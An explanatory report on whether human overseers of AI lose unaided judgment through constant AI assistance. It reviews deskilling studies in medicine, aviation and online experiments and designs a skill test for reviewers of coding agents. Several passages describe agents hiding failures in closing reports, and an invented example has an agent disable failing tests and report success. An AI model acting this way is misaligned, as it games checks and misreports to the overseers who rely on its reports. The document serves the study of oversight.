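# Testing whether human overseers keep unaided judgment about AI behavior over time

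## What overseers do and why their skill could fade unnoticed

Human oversight of AI means people monitor what an AI system does, check what it produces, and step in when something is wrong. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many companies promise it in their policies. An overseer is anyone responsible for judging whether an AI system's output or conduct is acceptable, such as a full-time reviewer, a software engineer approving a change, or a researcher deciding whether to believe an experiment's results.

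Overseers increasingly judge AI behavior with assistance, meaning summaries, critiques, warning flags or a suggested verdict from another AI system or the one under review. Unaided judgment means judging without this assistance, though overseers may still use non-AI tools such as text search. People who always judge with assistance may gradually lose the ability to judge without it, while their daily results look as good as ever. That loss would matter because assistance can miss a fault, and the overseer's own judgment is then the only check left. Assistance may well miss the same faults as the system under review if both come from one developer.

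### The work, and the help that comes with it

Rating answers is the simplest of these jobs. A person reads two chatbot replies and marks the better one, and the developer trains the model on many such choices, so a careless rating both misjudges the answer and skews the training. Long or technical answers are hard to rate well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews the research and notes that people mistake a fluent style or citations for accuracy. An AI critique that lists likely faults before the rater decides offers some protection against this.

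An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, with little human direction. It leaves behind its written reasoning, the tools it called, the files it changed and a closing report. Overseers can't rely on the closing report alone, because agents sometimes conceal failures in it, but the rest of the record is long, dense and scattered, so it takes a long time to read. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. A researcher who wanted to follow every hour of that work would need about three days for each day worked, so people read summaries instead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, describing colleagues as depending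 on the models "even to perceive the world".

Code review has changed most visibly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, and engineers still approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. When the company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them.

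Human reviewers, meanwhile, are commenting less on each line of code. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their starting rate for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the others. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code by the end, which would produce a fall of about this size if the number of comments stayed the same. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before, even though they are covering each line less thoroughly.

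Overseers' newest job is judging research that AI has produced. In one Anthropic experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in a week. The agents closed 97% and designed every experiment themselves. But the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, which a person could not have known from the score alone. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. Reading faster does not solve the difficulty of approving work at that level.

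Faster AI development adds to the pressure on reviewers. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with AI tentatively responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Although the exact multiple is uncertain, Anthropic itself expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

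### Bainbridge's irony

The idea that automation can weaken the skills of the people who supervise it is much older than today's AI systems. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms.

Her argument starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, they watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. Operators developed those skills by running the plant by hand on ordinary days. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level smoothly, with the fewest possible actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Automation removes this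 routine practice, and unused skills deteriorate, so a former expert who has spent years watching may now be close to a novice.

When an operator has to take over, something is already wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual. There may also be little notice and no time to learn what led up to the problem (Human Factors 101, *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020). Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on what they learned before the automation arrived, while their successors lack that knowledge.

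Bainbridge's argument about process-control operators also fits AI oversight. A code reviewer routinely reads ordinary changes, most of them sound, and learns from them what normal looks like. Assistance takes over much of that reading, so the reviewer meets the odd cases, where the summary is unclear or a flag seems doubtful, with less experience of the easy ones. Reviewers may also have stopped writing code, which is how many of them learned to read it, so they can lose practice at two jobs where Bainbridge's operators lost it at one. One Anthropic employee reported having written no code for about five months. Because Bainbridge's paper describes a mechanism and not a rate, how quickly judgment about AI conduct fades, if it does, needs to be measured separately.

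Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer who approves one request after another has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider another explanation or doubt a plausible account. As those habits weaken, the overseer loses touch with what the agent is doing and approves requests more easily. They also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human approval, so approvals from a tired or detached overseer can reward confident, skimmable output, which is even harder to scrutinize.

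This position paper draws its evidence from related areas: older automation research, studies of people writing essays with AI, and developers' own accounts of their work. None of it follows a group of AI overseers over months. The paper also addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorize while a plan is still unfolding. This is a fair point about how demanding oversight is, but only repeated measurement could settle whether overseers get worse at it.

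### Three failures that look the same

Overseers could lose skill without noticing, because their own confidence is a poor guide. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent delivered code with a silent defect, meaning one that the available automatic checks did not catch. Although the instructions had explained that these checks covered only basic functionality, participants missed 43 of 71 silent defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily found defects that made a check fail.

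Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57.1%, though one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with agent tools made no detectable difference. The study used single sessions, so it cannot show that anyone's skill had declined. A missed defect on its own also doesn't show why the person missed it. There are at least three possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

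One is deference, where the overseer could have found the fault but went along with the aid. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time even though the information they needed was available to check. A pilot who does not check an instrument may still know how to read it.

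An overseer can also lose track of the situation. Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is going on and what it means. Someone supervising several agents may not know that one of them changed its plan an hour ago. The Anthropic employee described something like this when they said of bad days, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Such a person may need a better handover or fewer agents, and retraining would not address the problem.

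An overseer may also miss a fault because they have lost the skill to recognize it, even with the whole record and time to read it. This is called skill decay, the loss of a trained skill after a period of little or no use, and the remedy is practice.

An invented example shows how to tell the possible causes of a reviewer's mistake apart. Twenty reviewers at a company check coding agents' work records for tasks that the agents reported as finished but did not finish. The reviewers normally see an AI assistant's summaries and warning flags, but the company assesses them without either at the start and again after six months. During normal work, an agent told to repair a payment program switches off two failing tests and reports success. The assistant's summary reads "all tests pass", with no flag, and a reviewer approves the work. The company's log records only a wrong approval. The reviewer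 might have trusted the summary, lost track of the agent's work among the other records open on her screen, or forgotten that a drop in the number of tests is a reason to look closer.

More cases with the assistant switched on would not show which of the three reasons explains her misses, and correct verdicts would not prove much, since the assistant might have supplied them. The company could instead give her a similar record without the assistant, complete from the first step, with enough time and nothing else to watch. She would then have no summary to defer to and no earlier event she could have missed. If she finds the disabled tests, her skill is intact and the company should look at how she uses the assistant or at her workload. If she keeps missing such faults, lack of skill is the most likely explanation. She may never have had the skill, so the company also needs her result from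 the start. The two results are comparable only if the access rules (the tools and information a person may use during a test) are the same both times.

### Why good assisted work is weak evidence of skill

Psychologists who study training make a related distinction between performance, which is what people can do during practice or just after it, and learning, which is the lasting change that still shows later and in new circumstances. In a 2015 review, *Learning Versus Performance*, Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork showed that performance is an unreliable sign of learning. For example, in a 1979 experiment, John Shea and Robyn Morgan had people practice three patterns of arm movement, either one pattern at a time or in mixed order. People who practiced one pattern at a time were faster during practice, but those who practiced in mixed order did better on tests given up to ten days later.

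An overseer's everyday results are performance in this sense, and they show what the person and the assistant achieve together. Those results may be excellent, and an organization that cares only about today's output could reasonably measure nothing else. But they don't establish what skill the person has retained. Studies that take the assistance away test that more directly.

In those studies, and in any test modeled on them, the retention interval is the time between the last training or practice and the test. It is easy to state for a reviewer whose only practice was a course that ended in March, but harder for one who has worked every day since then, always with a summary on the screen. Transfer is the use of a learned skill on cases that differ from those it was learned on. In near transfer the cases are still similar, as when a reviewer who learned to spot disabled tests notices a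 deleted one. Far transfer involves much less similar cases, as when the same reviewer notices that an agent invented the data in a research report.

A desirable difficulty is a condition that makes practice harder now but improves later performance, as the mixed order did in Shea and Morgan's experiment. Assistance removes difficulties from oversight work, and some of these aren't worth keeping, since nobody learns much from a badly formatted log. But having to form a view of the record before seeing the summary may be a desirable difficulty. It takes time on every case, and only a later test without the summary can show whether it preserves any skill.

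## Evidence that assistance weakens later unaided judgment

Several research groups have taken AI assistance away from people who had been using it and measured how well they worked alone. People often did worse in the minutes after using AI, and those who relied on it while learning something new tended to learn less. The evidence that experienced people lose skills they already had is much weaker. The best-known study suggesting this has serious problems, and a later study in the same field found no such loss.

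### Experienced doctors and pilots

The best-known study comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced this software at the end of 2021 and afterwards switched it on or off depending on the date. It compared examinations that the same 19 doctors did without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three months after.

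The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

Disuse is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still worked without AI on many days. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questioned whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to waiting for the software's marker may search the screen less actively. In an earlier experiment that Budzyń and colleagues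 cite, doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. Such a habit could harm patients as much as a lost skill would, but might be quicker to reverse.

The drop may also be unrelated to AI. The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without the software, and much else changed in that time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani pointed out that busier or more tired doctors might find less. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients in the two periods differed in several ways, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect what they find. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centers where they had been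 highest, which would be expected if those centers had an unusually good three months before the software was introduced.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that used AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' unaided performance had deteriorated, and that clinical trials may therefore exaggerate how much the software helps. But the same figures would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The researchers could adjust only for recorded patient characteristics, and they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients.

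Critics disagree about what the doctors might have lost. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) consider this difficult to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. It would fit a narrower loss, though, in which doctors still notice the most dangerous growths but overlook some smaller ones. In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skill that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. The Polish team replied that its work was "hypothesis-generating" and that the field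 needed rigorous trials.

A Norwegian study that followed doctors for longer found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 doctors at three clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Across 5,013 examinations, the team counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then dropped to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better or worse than their rate before AI. The researchers had predicted that the improvement would last.

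This study is better evidence than the Polish one in some respects, since the researchers planned it in advance and removed the AI completely. But it had no separate group working without AI, and it could have missed some kinds of loss. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The study did not count small polyps. For the experienced doctors, the average examination in the last phase took place about four months after the average AI-assisted one, so a dip lasting a week or two would have been hard to see. Their results are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds.

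A larger Japanese study also found no loss. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports on 53 doctors who performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In the examinations without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, while the others showed no significant change. A critique of the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that examinations without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Sicker patients may also have ended up in the group without AI, because the researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics but did not randomize them. Neither explanation suggests that the doctors' unaided skill had declined, although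 an excess of sicker patients could have hidden a small decline.

Sánchez (2026) reviewed clinical studies of AI assistance in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI does not show how large or lasting the effects are. That seems a fair reading of the colonoscopy results, which leave open whether detection software weakens experienced doctors' unaided judgment at all.

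Aviation researchers have studied similar problems for longer, and they do not fully agree either. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues as evidence that automation leaves pilots' manual flying skills largely intact. On their account, it instead weakens pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to the letters, cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as showing that excessive automation diminished manual skills. For AI overseers, the cognitive skills matter more than the manual ones, because most of their work is diagnosis.

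### Minutes after the AI is gone

Experiments can settle what the hospital studies could not, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group solved problems with a sidebar chatbot that already had the answers and would give them on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave the group three more problems. The other group solved all the same problems without AI.

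In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the other group 74%. Part of this gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could avoid exclusion by asking it for answers. In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without AI, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. The AI group then solved 71% and the other group 77%, a smaller gap but still statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the other group 89%.

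A session of about 15 minutes is unlikely to have erased anyone's knowledge of fractions. The group without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 practice problems, so it may have been better warmed up. Nobody's pay depended on correct answers, and the AI group skipped more problems in two of the three experiments, which suggests that some people gave up rather than tried and failed.

In the second experiment, scores on the final problems varied with how people had used the chatbot. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people who had no AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who asks for hints. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they cannot say whether the effect would have lasted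 until the next day.

### Judging news items over four weeks

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) studied a task much closer to an overseer's. Participants judged whether a news headline with a picture was real or AI-generated. As in a review of an AI agent's work, each case had a correct verdict, and participants had to find clues that something was wrong. The researchers also tested the same people repeatedly over a month, with and without AI.

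The researchers recruited 105 adults online, of whom 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. The sessions took place at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each one, participants first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same four items with a chatbot, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone. The chatbot could search the web and was instructed to persuade people of the correct answer.

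While people had the chatbot, their accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. The effect on their unaided judgment depended on when the researchers measured it:

| Unaided test | Time since last using the chatbot | Change in accuracy from start to week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| End of each session | Minutes | Down 15.3 points |
| Beginning of each session | Two weeks (no earlier session at the start) | Down 6.8 points, not statistically significant |

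The drop in accuracy at the end of the sessions came almost entirely from fake items, while accuracy on real items stayed about the same. If people had only become more inclined to call items real, their accuracy on real items should have risen. They therefore seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, at least in the minutes after using the chatbot. For an overseer, missing fakes would be the worse kind of error, because it means letting faulty work through.

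The test at the beginning of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, because people who had lost an ability should still lack it two weeks later. Compared with the start of the study, accuracy on this test was slightly higher after two weeks and 6.8 points lower after four, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. People may therefore have lost substantial skill or none. Rani and colleagues think that people partly recovered between sessions and that the sharper drop came at least partly from short-term dependence or tiredness.

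The study had no comparison group that did everything except talk to the chatbot, so it cannot show that AI caused either decline. By the third session, people may have been bored with the task and tried less hard, especially in the last part of a 40-minute session. The later items may also have been harder by chance. The researchers picked them at random, but from a pool of only 49, and each person judged just four new ones per test.

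The published 15.3-point drop is a change over time, and without a group that followed the same schedule without AI, nobody knows how much AI contributed. As a hypothetical example, if such a group had dropped by 10 points at the end of its sessions, AI would explain only about 5 of the 15.3 points. But people often improve with practice, so the group might instead have gained 5 points, in which case the harm from AI would be about 20 points.

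Even with such a group, the researchers would have needed both unaided tests to tell a lasting loss from a temporary one. A drop that appears only at the end of a session suggests tiredness or reliance on the chatbot, while a drop that remains two weeks later suggests a loss of skill. The design included both tests, and a study of overseers could do the same.

Each participant also discussed only 12 items with the chatbot in a month, which is much less assistance than someone gets from using an assistant at work every day. The chatbot was unusually reliable because the researchers had removed in advance the six items it got wrong. Participants therefore had good reason to agree with it, and agreement rose from about 21% of their conversation at the start to 28.5% in week 4. A reviewer whose assistant is sometimes wrong might stay more alert.

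Some participants believed they had learned a lot. One said at the start that the AI taught nothing, but four weeks later said that the "AI taught me how to identify true information." The researchers classed this participant among the 18 of 67 whose confidence in the AI grew over the month. Average unaided accuracy did not improve, so these reports are poor evidence of skill.

Guiding questions might help. When the chatbot asked them instead of supplying facts, people tended to be less accurate about fake items during the conversation and more accurate afterwards, which resembles a desirable difficulty. But Rani and colleagues looked for correlations with 21 conversational strategies, so some would appear by chance, and they did not assign the strategies at random.

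### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The clearest evidence of harm concerns people who were still learning. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), about 1,000 high-school students practiced mathematics, some with unrestricted access to GPT-4. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that access raised the students' practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. Liu and colleagues note that a version of the AI designed to guide students did less harm.

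Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect outside an experiment, using data from an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph. In the almost three years after the release of ChatGPT, the odds that college students answered a word problem correctly under supervision fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Without supervision, the odds went up. The researchers could not see which students used AI, and the 25% estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2% to 44%. Still, it is hard to explain the opposite trends without AI use.

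*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) cites a programming study by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI assistance weakened people's understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code. Code reviewers need these skills. Shen and Tamkin also found ways of using AI that preserved learning, in which people stayed mentally engaged with the problem.

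Wu and colleagues ran their own experiment with 124 people who had to put six objects in order using a set of logical clues. Everyone worked alone, then had 20 minutes of further practice, then worked alone again. During the practice, one group had no AI, while two others could pay a small penalty for each hint from a simulated AI that was always right. All three groups got better:

| Group | Gain in correctly placed objects per minute |
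|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 |
| AI with expensive hints | 1.66 |
| AI with cheap hints | 1.32 |

The difference between the first and last groups is only weakly supported, since it passed a one-sided test at the 10% level but would fail at the usual 5% level. In the final test, the groups placed equally many objects correctly, but people who had had cheap hints took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people who had had none. The word "deskilling" can be misleading here, because the group with cheap hints had improved since the start, though probably by less than it would have without AI. Someone who tested these people only at the end would find them slower than the group without AI and might conclude that AI had damaged a skill.

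Not all assistance during training does harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with or without AI. It reported better quality measures for those who trained with AI, but with only six doctors, a couple of talented trainees could account for the difference. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Students using a calculator still have to work out what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can do both that and the arithmetic.

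In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight trainee radiologists rated the severity of lung damage on 150 chest X-rays, some with AI support and some without. With AI, the trainees made smaller errors and agreed with one another more. The researchers described this as upskilling, but they did not retest the trainees without AI. The improvement may have disappeared once the software was off, as it largely did for the less experienced doctors in Norway.

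The studies differ in whether people already had the skill and in how soon the unaided test followed:

| Study | Did people already have the skill? | Time from AI use to unaided test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | Probably days | Same doctors earlier |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes, but seven were inexperienced | Months, on average | Same doctors earlier |
| Rani and colleagues | To some extent | Minutes, and two weeks | Same people earlier |
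| Liu and colleagues | Yes, at a basic level | None | Random group without AI |
| Wu and colleagues | They were learning it | A short break | Random group without AI |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | They were learning it | Varied | Problems less suited to AI |

Among people who already had the skill, the clear drops in unaided performance appeared soon after they had used AI. After gaps of two weeks or more, the drops were smaller or absent. This suggests a temporary change in habits or effort more than a lasting loss. However, the pattern rests on only a few studies, and those with longer gaps could have missed a moderate decline.

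### How far the results apply to AI overseers

None of these studies followed people whose job is to oversee AI systems. The closest study, by Rani and colleagues, tested members of the public who glanced at a headline and a picture. Reviewing a long record of an AI agent's work is more like diagnosing a patient than spotting a polyp, and AI may affect the two kinds of work differently. Sánchez found that AI helped doctors in trials of visual detection but not in the one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, where doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it.

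Overseers may also use assistance far more than anyone in these studies did. The Polish doctors had days without AI, and the people in the online experiments used it for minutes or hours in total. A reviewer might see an AI summary on every case for years. Longer exposure could cause a larger loss, but it could also give people time to learn when the assistant is unreliable. These results don't show which effect would be stronger.

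The findings about learners probably apply most directly to new overseers. Suppose one of the twenty reviewers at the invented company joined just before the first test and has worked with the AI assistant since her first day. She may do poorly without it on the first test and equally poorly six months later. The company would see no decline in her scores, because she never had the chance to build the skill the test measures.

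## Deciding what the test must show

The new reviewer's two poor scores are bad news if the company wanted to know whether its reviewers can do the job without the assistant, but they don't suggest that the assistant has weakened anyone's skill. A company that waits for the results before deciding which of these questions it is testing will be tempted to pick the one with the more comfortable answer. So before anyone writes a test case, the company should decide which faults reviewers must catch, which assistance to take away, which tools to leave in place and what it hopes to claim at the end.

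### Faults, assistance and tools

At the invented company, the fault is a falsely finished task, meaning that the agent reports completing work when the record shows it didn't. The agent may have switched off a failing test, written a function that returns the expected answer whatever the input, or described a check that it never ran. The test doesn't cover insecure code or agents that read passwords they had no reason to open, so a good result wouldn't be evidence that reviewers notice those problems.

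The company requires its reviewers, working without the assistant, to flag at least 70% of tasks falsely reported as finished and at most 10% of sound ones. The share of faulty tasks they flag is their hit rate, and the share of sound tasks they flag is their false-alarm rate. The company needs both numbers because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. Psychologists often combine the two into a single measure called d′ (d-prime).

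Suppose agents hand in 1,000 tasks in a month and 100 are falsely reported as finished. Reviewers who exactly meet the requirement catch 70 of these and miss 30. They also send back 90 of the 900 sound tasks, so more than half of the tasks they reject are fine. The hypothetical company accepts this because rechecking a task takes little time and a later round of testing finds most of the 30 misses. Without that later round, it should require reviewers to catch more than 70% of the false reports.

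The requirement applies to the team's average, which can hide weak reviewers. If fifteen reviewers catch 80% of the falsely finished tasks and the other five catch 40%, the team averages 70%. Since only one reviewer sees each task, a quarter of the work goes to people who miss more than half of the faults. The company could set the same requirement for each reviewer, but checking it would take many more cases per person.

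For the test, the company has to remove the summaries and warning flags, along with anything else that does the same job, such as a public chatbot into which a reviewer could paste the record, or a code editor that explains each change. The agent's own closing report stays, even though an AI system wrote it, because it is part of what the reviewer is judging. If reviewers take the test at home, the company should record how it checked for outside help and what those checks could have missed.

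The access rules should let reviewers use whatever they would still have if the assistant disappeared. At the invented company, this means the full record, text search, the project's documentation and the ability to rerun its automatic tests. A stricter test that allowed only the printed record would measure a different ability, and a reviewer who can do the job might fail it. The company should also fix the time allowed per case, since reviewers will find more faults in an hour than in ten minutes. The test should use past records, because withholding assistance from someone judging live work could let a real fault through.

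### Three claims

A test can support three different claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before it:

| Claim | Evidence the company needs |
|---|---|
| The team meets the minimum now | One unaided test and a minimum fixed in advance |
| The team has declined since the start | Two unaided tests of equal difficulty, under the same access rules |
| Assistance caused the decline | Both tests, plus similar reviewers who worked without assistance over the same months |

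A team can decline and still be good enough, for example if its hit rate falls from 90% to 80%. It can also be inadequate without having declined, like the new reviewer. To decide whether to rely on the reviewers next month, the company needs only the claim about the minimum, so it could skip the earlier test. The claim about decline is useful as a warning, since a team that has dropped 10 points in six months may drop further.

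The cause matters when the invented company chooses a remedy, since changing how reviewers use the assistant would achieve little if the problem is overwork. But to get evidence about the cause, the company would have to pick ten of its twenty reviewers at random and have them work without the assistant for six months. That would slow them down and still leave only ten people in each group. The company decides to test the other two claims and make no claim about the cause.

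### Why a large drop without the assistant does not prove lost skill

The company can't establish the third claim just by showing that its reviewers judge cases far better with the assistant than without it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, explains why that difference doesn't show that they have come to depend on the assistant. The paper is about people who check whether online claims are true, but its reasoning applies equally to people who check agents' work. It separates two quantities.

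The Epistemic Transfer Effect compares how well people do later, without AI, after different kinds of practice:

ETE(c, k) = E[Y(c) − Y(k)]

Here c is the practice under study, such as six months of work with an assistant, and k is the alternative, such as six months of work without one. Y is accuracy on a delayed test that uses new cases and allows no AI assistance, and E is the average over people and cases. Both groups must have the same delay, kind of cases and access rules. They must also take the same tests in between, because taking a test is a form of practice.

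Tool-Removal Cost compares how well people do now, with and without the assistant, after the same practice:

TRC(c) = E[Z(with) − Z(without)]

Z is accuracy on an immediate test in which chance decides which cases come with the assistant. Trattner keeps the word "cost" but stresses that the quantity measures only what the assistant currently adds. It depends on how good the assistant is as well as on how good the people are. Some invented results for the company's reviewers show how misleading it can be as a measure of skill:

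| | Correct verdicts with assistant | Correct verdicts without | Tool-Removal Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| After six months, with a better assistant | 97% | 75% | 22 points |
| After six months, with a worse assistant and weaker reviewers | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

In the second row, the figure in the last column has risen by 7 points, although the reviewers are as good as before. In the third row, the reviewers have become 10 points worse, but that figure hasn't changed. To track the reviewers' skill, the company should use the middle column and ignore the last one.

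The Epistemic Transfer Effect is closer to what the company would want, but it doesn't measure decline either. A group can fall behind without getting worse, as the puzzle solvers did in Wu and colleagues' experiment. If reviewers who work without the assistant improve from 70% to 80% while those who use it stay at 70%, the effect is −10 points. To claim that assistance caused a decline, the company would have to show that the assisted group got worse and that the other group declined less or not at all.

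The measured effect of practicing with AI also depends on what it is compared with. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, people score 70% on the delayed test after practicing with AI, 70% after practicing without it and 60% after no practice. Practicing with AI therefore had no effect on unaided scores compared with ordinary practice, but raised them by 10 points compared with no practice. People in the example also score 20 points higher when they have the AI, and someone who saw only that gap might have called them dependent.

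Real data can be harder to interpret. Trattner describes a study in which 552 American adults practiced judging ten health claims, either with one of two versions of an AI tool or with sources alone. One version gave its verdict first, and the other showed evidence and asked for the person's own judgment first. Immediately after practicing, the people with AI judged four new claims with the tool and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the verdict-first group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the evidence-first group. But the unaided claims always came last, so tiredness may have contributed to both drops, and practice may have made them smaller.

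About eight days later, 474 of the participants returned and judged sixteen new claims without AI. People who had seen the evidence first did no better than people who had been given the verdict. The estimate slightly favored the verdict group, but it was too imprecise to show that the two versions were equally good. The study also used different claims at each stage and had no group without practice, so it can't establish whether anyone's skill rose or fell. A company that tests its reviewers first with the assistant and then without it would have the same problem.

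### How much understanding is enough

The claim about a minimum requires a definition of that minimum. In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a general one, called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least that a person in a particular role must still understand about a task, when working with AI assistance, for their oversight to be meaningful. They don't expect overseers to be able to do the whole job by hand. A software reviewer, for instance, has to know what must always be true of the program and how it could fail, but needn't remember the programming language's syntax.

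The threshold has three parts. An overseer must be able to verify an output, which means looking for unsupported steps and contradictions behind fluent wording. They must be able to reconstruct the reasoning, including the assumptions and trade-offs, when something has gone wrong. And they must recognize limits, such as missing evidence that should stop the work or send it to someone else. At the invented company, a test question for each might look like this:

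| Ability | Test question |
|---|---|
| Verifying | The agent reports that all tests pass. Does the record support this? |
| Reconstructing | The repaired payment program works for purchases but fails for refunds. Which of the agent's assumptions led to this? |
| Recognizing limits | The record stops before the final test run. Should you approve the task, reject it or pass it on? |

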